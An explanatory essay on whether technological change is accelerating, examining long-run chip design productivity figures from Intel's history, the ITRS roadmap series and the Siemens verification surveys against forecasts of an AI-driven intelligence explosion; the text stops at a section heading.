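# Is technological change accelerating? Evidence from chip design productivity and other long-run measures

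## What would it mean for technological change to accelerate?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves at an increasing rate. People who hold this view often argue that the pace has been rising for decades and that a far larger change, driven by artificial intelligence, is therefore near. Their favourite example is computer chips. Engineers design chips on computers, better chips make faster computers, and faster computers run better design software. This loop seems like it should speed itself up.

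The futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) counts computer-aided design among the technologies that supply tools for their own next generation. In a talk on the website Edge, he said that engineers drew the first computers in pencil, while later engineers chose some high-level parameters and let software work out twelve levels of detail. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026), the Californian start-up Ricursive Intelligence has raised US$335 million to pursue this loop by building AI that designs better chips, which would then run better AI.

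The data on chips is also unusually good. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is probably the best-known trend in technology. The Soft Machines blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* separates three uses of the name: a prediction about transistor counts, a looser statement about computing power, and a shorthand for accelerating change in general. People often go from the first use to the third without giving the argument needed to connect them.

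The larger change in the forecast is an intelligence transition, a period in which AI takes over most of the thinking work behind technological progress. This definition doesn't specify a speed, so a person can expect a transition and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, uses "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up of AI progress itself, with years of advances arriving in months or less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility of a series of large changes across many fields instead of one big step when human-level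 AI arrives.

Whether chips are a good precedent for this is a separate question. Chan and colleagues list chips and chip-design tools as an existing feedback loop. In their account, AI research may differ because AI would do a larger share of the work of producing its own successor.

### Larger steps, steady percentages, rising percentages

If a chip starts with 1,000 transistors and the number doubles every two years, the first two years add 1,000 transistors, the next two add 2,000, and the two after that add 4,000. Counted in transistors, each increase is twice as large as the one before. The computer scientist Jim Gray made the same point in *What Next?* (1999), noting that if storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months bring as much new storage as everyone has ever built.

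But the count grows by about 41% a year at both the start and the end. Growth by a constant percentage each year is called exponential growth, and its doubling time stays the same. A savings account at 2% interest also grows this way. It pays a little more each year than the year before, but people wouldn't normally call that acceleration.

Acceleration, or super-exponential growth, is a stronger condition. The yearly percentage itself has to rise, so that doubling times shrink.

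Much popular writing confuses these meanings. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes pundits who say that innovation is "accelerating exponentially" and calls the claim "utter nonsense". That seems slightly unfair, since the phrase is literally true of the savings account, where the yearly step grows exponentially along with the balance. But that claim is too weak to support the forecast. Under steady exponential growth, the next twenty years multiply the quantity by the same factor as the last twenty did, and no date stands out as the one when everything changes. Only a rising percentage growth rate gives a reason to expect a larger factor in the next twenty years.

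Plotting a quantity on a logarithmic scale shows whether its growth is accelerating. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as tall as the gap from 10 to 100. If a quantity A grows exponentially at rate k, then log A(t) = log A(0) + kt, which is a straight line with slope k. Because the slope is the growth rate, the line bends upward if growth accelerates and downward if it slows. On an ordinary scale, steady exponential growth and accelerating growth both curve upward, so an upward curve there isn't enough to show acceleration.

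The test needs a quantity with a sensible unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of computer chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. Transistors can be counted, but the quality of design software has no agreed unit, so someone who wants to show that it is improving at an accelerating rate, or that it isn't, can strengthen their case by choosing a suitable scale.

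### S-curves and chains of S-curves

Most individual technologies follow an S-curve. They improve slowly at first, then quickly, then level off as they near some limit. The usual equation, the logistic, is exponential growth minus a term that starts tiny and eventually cancels it. If A is the technology's current level, K is the limit and k is the growth rate when A is close to zero, the yearly proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K). When A is a hundredth of K, the rate is 99% of k and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The rate is half of k when A reaches half of K, and zero when A reaches K.

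That formula implies that the growth rate of a logistic falls from the beginning. The middle of the S is steep only in absolute terms. On a logarithmic plot, the curve starts out almost straight and then bends down, never up. So if a long record bends up on such a plot, a single S-curve of this kind cannot explain it.

A series of technologies can sustain exponential improvement even if each one eventually levels off. Computing, for example, moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits as each technology approached its limits. If each new technology arrives about when the old one levels off, and improves about as fast as the old one did at its peak, the combined record looks like one long exponential. If each improves faster than the last, the combined record rises faster than an exponential. If the next one arrives late, the record falls below the exponential.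 Soft Machines stresses that continuous progress needs a continuous supply of new technologies, which nothing guarantees. Still, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that a noisy exponential best fits large collections of long-run performance data, and that the S-curves people find in short stretches do not hold up over the long term.

Handovers can also make steady change look like acceleration. Ten years of data around a handover will show a flat stretch followed by a steep one, even though the trend over a longer period may be straight.

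### A steady series against an accelerating one

Suppose two series both start at 1. Series A doubles every 2 years. Series B takes 4 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 years, then 3.24, and so on). B takes 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) years to double n times. This is less than 40 for every n, so B grows without limit as year 40 approaches.

| Year | Series A | Series B | Length of B's current doubling |
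|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 10 | 32 | 7 | 3.2 years |
| 20 | about 1,000 | about 100 | 2.1 years |
| 30 | about 33,000 | about 9,000 | 1 year |
| 36 | about 260,000 | about 3.8 million | 5 months |

By year 20, Series A has grown about 1,000-fold and Series B about 100-fold. Although B is accelerating and A is growing at a steady rate, B stays below A until about year 33. The speed of growth, even the very fast growth chips are famous for, is therefore not evidence for or against acceleration. B's acceleration shows in its doubling time, which has nearly halved by year 20.

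That is difficult because B completes only three doublings in its first eleven years, and successive doublings differ in length by less than five months. A vague starting date or a few noisy measurements would hide the shrinkage.

Series B is a milder version of a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In Ord's account of that model, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of year 4. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity, as the pattern would break down first.

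A quantity whose growth accelerates does not always become infinite at a fixed date. One that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on is accelerating, but it stays finite at every future date. An upward bend on the plot is not enough to tell which kind of growth is under way.

### Output, input and the ratio between them

So far the quantity on the vertical axis has been unspecified, but the choice matters a lot. It could be output, such as the number of transistors on the newest chip or the speed of the newest computer. It could be input, meaning the engineers, researchers, money and computer time used to produce that output. Or it could be output per unit of input. ITIF notes that economists usually start from a ratio of this kind, output per hour of work, when they try to measure technological progress. The equivalent for chips is design productivity, which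 is design output per engineer per year, usually measured in transistors or logic gates.

Output equals input times the ratio of output to input, so output growth can accelerate because either input or the ratio grows faster. For example, a company's engineers might each get 10% more productive every year for twenty years, while the company expands its staff by 5% a year in the first decade and 30% a year in the second. Its output would then grow by about 15% a year in the first decade and 43% a year in the second, with all of the acceleration coming from hiring. Output can also grow steadily for decades while the ratio falls, because ever more people are working to sustain that growth.

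The argument from chip design depends on the ratio of output to input. If computers that help design computers create a feedback loop, an engineer with this year's tools should get more done than one with last year's, and the gap should widen over time. A rising transistor count would not establish this. The forecast of an intelligence transition depends more on input, because AI systems that do research add to the research workforce, and could add to it much faster than universities can train people.

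### How a chip comes into being

Engineers design chips using electronic design automation (EDA), software that carries out or checks steps of the design. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the work into thirteen stages, many of which overlap, while the Semiconductor Industry Association uses five. A very small circuit, a counter that adds one on every tick of a clock, is enough to show the main steps.

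Chip design begins with a specification. Planners decide what the chip is for, how fast it must run, how much power it may draw, how large it can be and when it has to reach the market. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each block a share of the area.

Next, engineers describe the behaviour of each block in code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. The code for the counter amounts to one instruction, which adds one to the stored number at each tick. The code does not specify any transistors. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the code in most modern systems-on-chip is custom, and the rest comes from blocks that the company designed earlier or licensed from others.

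Software called a synthesis tool translates the code into logic gates, tiny circuits of a few transistors that each perform an operation such as AND or NOT. An eight-bit counter, for example, becomes eight one-bit memories and a handful of gates. The tool picks these parts from a catalogue supplied by the factory or another company, balancing speed against area and power. For a leading manufacturing process, the catalogue holds tens of thousands of variants.

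Placement gives every gate a position on the silicon, and routing connects the gates through a stack of metal layers, from about ten in a cheap phone chip to nineteen in a high-performance AI processor. Distance matters because a signal has to arrive before the next clock tick, which gives it 0.2 nanoseconds at 5 billion ticks a second. If the slowest path takes longer, engineers move gates, swap them for faster ones, or go back and change the code.

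Verification means checking before manufacture that the design does what it should. It starts as soon as there is code to check. Engineers can test an eight-bit counter completely because it has only 256 states. But a block with 300 one-bit memories has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so they simulate millions of random but legal inputs, compare the results with a reference model, and use mathematical proof for selected parts. Most of the planned tests go quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks. Chip companies usually employ more people in verification than in any other role.

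When the design passes its final checks, the company sends the finished layout to the factory. This step is called tape-out because the file used to be sent on magnetic tape. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates through which it projects light onto silicon. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Manufacturing takes roughly two to four months.

When the first chips come back from the factory, engineers test them. If the design can go into production without changes, it is called a first-silicon success. Otherwise the company corrects the design and has the factory make it again, which is called a respin. Fixing a small fault may require new masks for only some of the metal layers. For a serious fault, the team has to repeat design, verification and layout, and usually needs a complete new set of masks. In both cases, the team has to wait for the factory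 again.

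## How much more does a chip engineer produce than in the 1970s?

By the chip industry's own figures, a designer in 2011 produced about 300 times as many logic gates a year as a designer in 1990. Rougher figures from 1979 suggest that output per designer has grown by a factor of thousands since then. The average growth from 1990 to 2011 was about 31% a year, which is fast, but the rate fluctuated without rising over time. More than half of the growth came from a few steps in which engineers reused existing blocks.

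### Drawing transistors by hand

Intel's engineers in the 1970s did most of their design work with pencil and paper. They drew circuits transistor by transistor, and draftsmen turned the drawings into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory prints on the silicon. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes the few jobs that computers did. These included storing and checking layouts, which had become too complicated to keep on paper, and simulating circuits of up to a few hundred transistors. Intel also tried to simulate the logic of a whole processor, the 8086, but failed because its engineers had filled the chip with space-saving structures that the simulator's generic gates could not represent.

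These methods were good enough for Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. The 8086 of 1978 had 29,000. In January 1979, two Intel speakers told a conference at Caltech that design was becoming the industry's main problem.

Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, estimated that a layout designer completed five to ten devices (in effect, transistors) a day, including the time to check and correct the drawing. *A contemporary perspective on design automation and VLSI in the 80's* gives a similar figure for new logic, fewer than ten "debugged transistors" a day. Output per designer had been falling as chips became more complex. Lattin expected very-large-scale integration (VLSI) chips, with about a hundred thousand transistors, by 1982, and calculated that one such chip would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug. That is about 830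 transistors per person-year, not counting the work of designing the logic.

The other speaker was Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, Moore (1979) plotted the person-months needed to define, design and lay out a chip, starting in 1959. This effort doubled every two and two-thirds years. He expected the number of devices on a chip to double every two years from then on. Together, these rates imply that devices per person-month would grow by only 9% a year. Moore assumed that the cost of a person-month would rise by 10% a year, so the design cost per device would stay about constant. Manufacturing cost hardly depended on a chip's complexity, so design would become the larger expense.

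Until then, the most complex chips had doubled their device count every year. The same calculation for that period has devices per person-month growing about 54% a year, so productivity growth was apparently slowing sharply in 1979. The comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, because the most complex chips were mostly memories, which repeat one small cell thousands of times. Moore admitted that he didn't have "the slightest idea" how the industry would use so many transistors outside memory.

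Lattin's remedy was to make processors more like memories. He divided the total number of devices on a chip by the number that someone had to draw. The ratio was 1.06 for the 8080 processor of 1974, so people drew nearly every device separately. It was 4.4 for the 8086, whose 29,000 devices required only 6,600 drawings. Lattin calculated that raising the ratio to between 10 and 20 would cut the layout of the 1982 chip from 60 person-years to 5, without anyone drawing faster. Copying more raises the count of transistors per engineer, which affects all the later figures too.

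### Simpler rules and standard parts

Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto developed a chip design method that more people could learn. Designers gave up some density for regular structures and simple layout rules. Mead (1979) argued for a clean, standard interface between many small design groups and a few chip factories, because factories were becoming very expensive while good ideas could come from anywhere. *The MPC Adventures* (1981) traces how the method spread through a textbook, a 1978 course at MIT and shared manufacturing runs for designs from many places. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, calls the result a paradigm shift in digital design. She is judging her own work, but it did become normal for design companies to be separate from factories.

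The textbook also influenced Intel. For the 80286 processor, engineers began with a program that modelled what the chip should do at each clock tick. The program assumed that every signal would settle before the next tick, so one group could check the logic while another made sure the circuits were fast enough. People still translated the model into gates and transistors by hand, then compared the two versions signal by signal.

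Standard cells removed much of this translation. A standard cell is a small ready-made gate, drawn once to a fixed height so that software can line it up in rows with others. The 386 processor, released in 1985, used a technology called CMOS, in which engineers gained much less from tuning each gate individually than they had in Intel's earlier circuit technology. Gelsinger and colleagues report that software from the University of California, Berkeley simplified the logic and arranged the cells for most of the chip's control circuits. Many engineers were sceptical until they saw the layouts. When Intel later set out to create one cell library for the whole company, every project group wanted its own special cells, and getting the groups to agree became one of the most political jobs at Intel.

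Gate arrays took standardization further. The factory makes chips covered with ready-made gates, and the customer's engineers decide only how to wire the gates together. In *Studies in VLSI technology economics. IV. Models for gate array design productivity* (1989), Fey and Paraskevopoulos modelled productivity in 70 designs from five large corporations. The designs dated from 1983 to 1988, and most were gate arrays of up to 25,000 gates. Modelled productivity had a correlation of 0.85 with observed productivity, so the model accounts for roughly 72% of the variation between projects.

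One use of the model was to calculate a normalized productivity, which adjusts for differences between design tasks so that companies can compare their teams. Raw counts don't allow this, because an engineer who produces twice as many gates as a colleague may simply have had an easier chip. The designs cover only about five years, which is too short to settle whether growth was accelerating. But Fey and Paraskevopoulos tried to adjust for these differences, and the better-known figures for later years do not.

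### Writing code instead of drawing circuits

The 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, over four times as many as the 386, and reused less of earlier chips' designs. Intel doubted it could find, train and manage a proportionally larger team, so it built a system that turned code into layout without anyone drawing a schematic. Engineers described the chip's behaviour in a language Intel had written for the purpose, and software handled synthesis, placement and routing using cells from a cell library.

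Gelsinger and colleagues believe this was the first system of its kind in a major microprocessor project, although other companies were building similar ones. They stress that it depended on combining CMOS circuits, a precise design language and automatic synthesis. Intel used it only for the control logic, which was the most tedious part. People still laid out the regular parts of the chip by hand to make them small and fast.

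About 100 people eventually worked on the 486. If all of them had worked on it from its start in 1986 until 1989, each would have produced about 4,000 transistors a year. That is five times the figure implied by Lattin's estimates, and the real number was probably higher because the team took time to grow. An industry estimate for 1990 is 16,000 transistors per designer-year, or 19 times Lattin's figure, but it describes design in code rather than a processor with large hand-drawn sections. Growth during the 1980s was therefore about 17% to 31% a year. Both ends are rough because the three figures cover different kinds of chips and different parts of the work.

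After the 486, Intel kept the same basic sequence of steps for later generations and improved the tools. Each improvement moved the bottleneck. On the Pentium, released in 1993, the slow part was laying out by hand the circuits that carry and process data. Some training and a few new tools tripled the layout designers' productivity within weeks. Functional verification then grew faster than the chips did, and the simulations it required came to use more than 80% of Intel's design computing. Gelsinger and colleagues report that engineers generally invented a new tool when an old method became too painful.

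Intel's design process had the feedback loop that makes chips a popular example of accelerating change. The company designed the 486 on computers containing the 386, and the Pentium on computers containing the 486. It also pooled its workstations around the world so that simulations could run on machines where it was night. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the extra computing power with a very significant gain in productivity since the 1990s. Figures over a longer period are needed to tell whether the gain grew with each generation of chips.

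### The roadmap's figures for 1990 to 2011

The longest series comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which the chip industry set out the technical progress it expected and needed. ITRS's *Design* (2001) gives estimates by the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest of how many logic gates one designer completes in a year, counting four transistors as one gate. Its values for 2003 and 2005 were forecasts. The 2007, 2009 and 2011 editions of *Design* extend the series.

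| Year | Gates per designer-year | Growth per year since the previous entry | What ITRS credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,000 | – | Design in code (starting point) |
| 1993 | 5,550 | 12% | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing |
| 1995 | 9,090 | 28% | Engineers who can take a block from code to layout |
| 1997 | 40,000 | 110% | Reuse of blocks of up to 75,000 gates |
| 1999 | 56,000 | 18% | Reuse of blocks of up to 1 million gates |
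| 2001 | 91,000 | 27% | Closely integrated tools from code to layout |
| 2003 | 125,000 | 17% | Closely integrated verification tools |
| 2005 | 200,000 | 26% | Modelling at a level above the code |
| 2007 | 600,000 | 73% | Reuse of blocks of over 1 million gates |
| 2009 | 1,200,000 | 41% | Many identical processor cores on one chip |
| 2011 | 1,200,000 | 0% | A new tool for software only |

Output per designer grew by an average of about 33% a year from 1990 to 2001. Almost half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came between 1995 and 1997, when output rose 4.4-fold. ITRS credits this rise to design reuse, the use of existing or licensed blocks. Growth averaged 20% a year over the other nine years.

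The rates in the table rise until 1997, fall, rise again with the next large step in reuse, and then drop to zero. If productivity were accelerating, they would rise steadily. Averages over longer periods are weak evidence either way, because moving the end date by two years changes the conclusion. From 2001 to 2011 the average is 29% a year, a little below the 33% of the period before. If the second period ends in 2009 instead, its average is 38%, and productivity seems to have accelerated.

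It is also possible to separate copying from everything else in the series. The three reuse steps, together with the step for identical cores, multiply output about 37-fold. The remaining steps multiply it about 8-fold between 1990 and 2009, or 12% a year. The split is crude, because engineers have to connect and verify blocks that they reuse, and better tools make this easier. Still, 12% is not far above the 9% a year implied by Moore's figures in 1979. (What a gate count says about useful progress is a further dispute.)

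### How far to trust the series

Gartner/Dataquest measured the 1990 value, then estimated how much each new method had added or would add. Every later value is the previous one multiplied by the estimate for a new method. This is why the table has neat steps, each tied to one method, which is not how a large industry normally changes.

The later values also match earlier forecasts exactly. In 2001, ITRS forecast 125,000 gates for 2003 and 200,000 for 2005, and the later editions give the same numbers. ITRS's *Design* (2003) forecast 600,000 for 2007, and the 2007 edition gave that number for its own year. The 2007 edition also forecast 1.2 million for 2009, which the 2009 edition repeated. ITRS had expected the 2003 gain to come from an "intelligent testbench" for verification, but the 2007 edition moved that method to 2011 and the 2011 edition moved it to 2012. The gain for 2003 still remained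 at 37.5%, under a different name. The later part of the series therefore seems closer to a plan than to a set of measurements.

The ITRS reports have smaller problems of the same kind. The 2003, 2007 and 2009 editions all state that productivity had grown by an average of 39.6% a year since 1990, but their tables give about 30%, 34% and 35%. ITRS also credits the 1995 productivity gain to the "tall-thin engineer", who can do every task from code to layout, but Gelsinger and colleagues date that ideal to the beginning of the 1980s and report that engineers have since become highly specialized.

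A Japanese roadmap group estimated 1999 productivity at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 with reuse. Gartner/Dataquest's figure for that year is 56,000. In 2003, ITRS suggested that the groups had looked at different kinds of chips, with different amounts of custom design. The gap between the estimates equals six to nine years of progress at 33% growth a year, and it could come entirely from what each group chose to count. Data this uncertain could hide a modest acceleration or slowdown.

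ITRS published one series in which growth accelerates, but its figures are requirements, meaning the productivity that designers would need for the rest of the roadmap to work out. They don't show that actual productivity growth accelerated. The series, from the 2001 edition, rises from 1.2 million transistors per designer-year in 2001 to 117.3 million in 2016. The implied growth rate increases from 29% a year in the first three years to 46% in the last three. In 2003, ITRS listed a slightly lower requirement, 113 million, for 2018.

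A more direct way to measure design software is to give old and new versions the same job. Kahng, Lee and Li (2016), in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, did this with versions of a leading placement and routing tool released between 2010 and 2015. On three small designs, the oldest version's layouts had 13% longer wires and used 9% more power, on average, than the newest version's. That is an improvement of 2 or 3% a year. The test measures the quality of the resulting chip, and an engineer's output could grow faster than that quality, for example because the tools handle larger blocks. Kahng and colleagues warn that the designs were small and the test was far from comprehensive. Even so, the software improved much more slowly on a fixed task than gate counts grew.

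### Fifteen million dollars or 342 million

ITRS used the productivity series to estimate chip design costs. Its 2001 estimate for a chip in a handheld organizer was $15 million. ITRS estimated that the same chip would have cost $342 million to design without the five new methods designers adopted between 1993 and 2001.

The second number is a counterfactual estimate from a model, and it is easy to reconstruct. Designing the 3-million-gate chip takes 33 designer-years at 91,000 gates per designer-year, and 750 at the 1990 rate of 4,000. In the model, the cost of a designer-year is the sum of salary and overheads, which start at $181,568 in 1990 and rise by 5% a year, and design software, which starts at $99,301 and rises by 3.9% a year. By 2001 a designer-year costs about $460,000. Multiplying this by 33 and by 750 gives roughly the two published costs.

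The costs differ by a factor of 23 because 91,000 is 23 times 4,000. The comparison restates the productivity series in dollars, so it adds no new evidence for the series. It also assumes that a company would have designed the same chip at any price. Most companies would have made a simpler chip rather than pay $342 million, an alternative that ITRS mentions.

The same calculation gave larger and larger savings in later editions. In 2003 the costs were $20 million with the new methods and $630 million without them. In 2007 they were about $15 million and $900 million, and in 2011 they were $25.7 million and $7.7 billion. The modeled chip grew from 3 million gates to 49 million, so designing it with 1990 methods became less and less realistic. The last version of the model dates from 2013. Kahng and colleagues report its estimate as $45.4 million for hardware and software together, against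 $1 billion without the innovations made after 2000.

### The design productivity gap

In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, warned that designers could not keep up with factories. The number of transistors available on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number an engineer could design was growing by 21%. This difference became known as the design productivity gap. At those rates, a company that wanted to use every available transistor would need about 14 times as many engineer-years per chip after a decade. Otherwise it would have to leave most of the transistors unused.

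The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rates. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) describes the same warning with growth of about 40% a year for manufacturing and 20% for design, which widens the gap less than fivefold in a decade. At 58% a year, transistor counts double every 18 months, while 40% is close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law. If productivity grew at 33%, the rate ITRS calculated for the years up to 2001, the gap against Moore's law would less than double in ten years.

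Foster argues that the industry never felt the effects of the gap, and looks for the reason in a 2012 survey of verification practice by the Wilson Research Group. Judging by the ITRS series, reuse was probably a large part of the reason. SEMATECH's 21% is almost the same as the average growth in that series outside the 1995 to 1997 jump, so its warning extended the ordinary trend at about the time companies were starting to fill chips with blocks they already had. In the ITRS cost model, designing a typical portable chip took 33 designer-years in 2001 and 41 in 2011, although the number of gates had grown 16-fold.

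Unlike Foster, ITRS described the gap as a threat to the industry in every one of these editions, even those whose cost model showed design spending under control. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the gap showed up as unused capacity. Kahng and colleagues report that factories kept doubling the density they offered with each generation, but that from 2007 leading products achieved only a 1.6-fold increase. After three generations, a chip improving at that rate has about half the density that the factory could have provided. "Never felt" therefore looks too strong, though the shortfall is far smaller than SEMATECH's rates implied.

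Foster also expects the problem to return in verification, where effort grows at what he calls a double exponential rate. He thinks the methods that closed the design gap will not be sufficient there. Taken literally, a double exponential means that the amount of work is growing at an accelerating rate. ITRS makes a similar claim about the complexity of the whole design process, and reports that microprocessor teams in 2001 already had two verification engineers for every design engineer. If the work becomes harder at an accelerating rate, design tools could also improve at an accelerating rate without making output per engineer grow any faster than before.

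## Have chip projects become shorter and more reliable?

Chip companies have mostly used gains in engineers' productivity to design larger chips rather than to finish the same chips sooner. There is little evidence that the average project takes fewer months than it did in 2001, and roughly two-thirds or more of projects have finished behind schedule since 2007. The share of chips that work the first time stayed near 30% for about twenty years but has since dropped to 5% in the industry's main survey, though part of the drop may come from a change in who answers the survey.

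### Calendar time and the roadmap's target

Figures from the 1970s and 1980s mostly measure effort, which gives only a rough idea of calendar time. In 1979 Moore estimated a growth rate for effort per chip that amounts to a 13-fold increase in a decade. A team of constant size would have needed 13 times as long, so companies had to hire. Lattin forecast that a 1982 chip would take 120 person-years, which is three years of work for 40 people. Intel's 486 took about three years, with a team that grew to about 100.

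By 2001, manufacturing a chip took weeks and was predictable, while design and verification took months or years and were hard to predict. Delays put a chip at a disadvantage because competing chips kept getting faster. The ITRS suggested that a week of design time was worth roughly 1% of a chip's clock speed, so a chip released ten weeks late had to be about 10% faster to compensate.

ITRS also set a target for the time to design a new system-on-chip, a chip that combines processors, memory and other parts of a device. The target was 12 months until 2006, 11 months in 2007 and 2010, 10 months in 2013 and 9 months in 2016. This is a cut of about 2% a year over fifteen years, during which the output that ITRS required of each designer rose 98-fold.

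Nearly all of this extra output was meant for larger chips. With the ten-person team that ITRS assumed, the targets implied a chip of 12 million transistors in 2001 and about 880 million in 2016. At the productivity targeted for 2016, a team of the same size could have finished the 2001 chip in under four days.

Even the 12 months for 2001 seems to have been more of a requirement than a measurement. In ITRS's cost model, the handheld-organizer chip has 12 million transistors and takes 33 designer-years to design, so ten designers would have needed more than three years.

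The same model is the main source on design cost. Its estimates for a typical portable chip rose by only 5 or 6% a year from 2001 to 2011, but they depend on the doubtful productivity series.

### The Wilson and Siemens surveys

The best evidence on projects since 2007 comes from a survey of engineers that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip design software formerly called Mentor, publishes about every two years. According to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the series is modelled on two surveys by Collett International Research in 2002 and 2004. Siemens pays Wilson Research Group to run the survey, but writes the questions and analyses the answers itself. It also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that verification is hard.

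The sample size has varied a lot. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) lists 201 participants for Collett's 2004 survey, 401 for 2007, a peak of 1,886 for 2014 and 1,492 for 2020. Harry Foster is Siemens EDA's chief scientist for verification and has led the series for most of its life. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 604 participants in the latest round, 320 working on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs (chips that customers configure after manufacture). The figures below exclude FPGA projects.

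Participants compare their project's completion with its original schedule, on a scale from more than 10% early to 50% or more behind. They also report how many versions of the chip the factory had to make before production, from one (first-silicon success) to "seven or more". Other questions cover the peak number of engineers on the project and the percentage of project time spent on verification.

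The survey counts each respondent once, so a processor that goes into a hundred million phones has no more weight than a sensor made in small numbers, and a project is counted twice if two of its engineers answer.

| Round | Design engineers at peak | Verification engineers at peak | Project time spent on verification | Projects behind schedule | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 49% | – | – |
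| 2010 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 56% | – | – |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 56% | 67% | – |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 57% | 61% | – |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 54% | 69% | – |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 53% | – | – |
| 2020 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 56% | 68% | 32% |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 75% | 14.4% |
| 2026 | – | – | about half | most | 5% |

The 2014 schedule figure comes from *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster 2017). That source also gives shares of verification time for 2014 and 2016, which differ by one percentage point from those in the later presentation.

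Foster deliberately doesn't ask engineers how much of their effort goes into verification. In Siemens EDA's *Part 5* (2013), he explains that asking would not work because nearly every article on the subject opens with the claim that the answer is 70%, a number for which he knew of no credible source. The number may still be about right. In 2020, design engineers spent 47% of their time on verification. Adding that to the work of the verification engineers gives about 75% of a team's time at peak staffing, although this is not an average over the whole project.

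### Teams grew, then stopped growing

The average peak team grew from 12.6 engineers in 2007 to 21.1 in 2014. The number of verification engineers rose 12.6% a year, and the number of design engineers 3.8%. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, on the 2018 round, takes this as a sign that companies had underestimated the work of verification. Teams then stayed at about 22 people until 2020. The growth rates in Siemens EDA's *Part 8* on the 2022 round imply a peak between 23 and 24.

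Verification teams may have grown early on partly because new processors did less to speed up the design of later chips. For decades, verification simulations ran faster each year because processor clock speeds rose. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler* reports that clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and that simulation then could not keep up with the growing complexity of designs. Companies with very large designs turned to emulators, special machines that imitate the chip in hardware. Verification teams more than doubled over roughly the same period. The article also points to another cause, the spread of systems-on-chip, in which hardware and software have to work together.

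Average team size was flat after 2014, but it varied widely with the size of the chip. In 2020, projects with more than 80 million gates peaked at about 34 engineers, and those with fewer than 1 million gates at about 10. Small sensor chips for cars and household devices were becoming more common, and a third of the projects were in the smallest group. A growing share of small chips can keep the average flat even if teams grow for chips of any given size. A product manager at the design software company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that headcounts were still rising for leading-edge chips. By 2020, it was no longer unusual for processor projects to have five verification engineers for each design engineer, compared with two to one in 2001.

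### Shorter schedules in 2020?

Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* says of the 2020 survey round that designs have become larger, design time has shortened and team sizes are essentially flat. The survey supports the claims about design size and team size, but the article gives no figure in months for design time. Its two charts cover team size and completion against the original schedule, and Foster's presentation of project resources and results has no chart of project length either.

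Lateness is a poor measure of how long projects take. A project planned for 20 months that takes 24 is 20% late, and so is one planned for 10 months that takes 12. If managers plan for shorter projects as tools improve, the share behind schedule can stay at two-thirds even while projects get much shorter. It can also stay there while projects get longer. The steady figures do show that companies had not become better at predicting how long a chip would take.

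The evidence is better on how companies kept larger chips from taking longer to design. A marketing manager at Synopsys, another design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip might have had 20 blocks ten years earlier, half of them reused, and now had 60, with 70% reused. By these figures, the number of new blocks rose from 10 to 18 while the total tripled. Companies also do more of the work in parallel. An architect can divide a chip into blocks small enough for the software to handle, and a large group of computers can then work on the timing of all the blocks at once. Ten or twenty years earlier, engineers had to do more of this in sequence because they lacked the computing power.

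This evidence does not show whether the industry reached ITRS's nine months in 2016. The average project that year had about as many design engineers as ITRS had assumed, but it also had 11.6 verification engineers, and 69% of projects ran late. A single fast project, such as OpenAI's nine-month chip, is weak evidence about the average.

### From 30% to 5%

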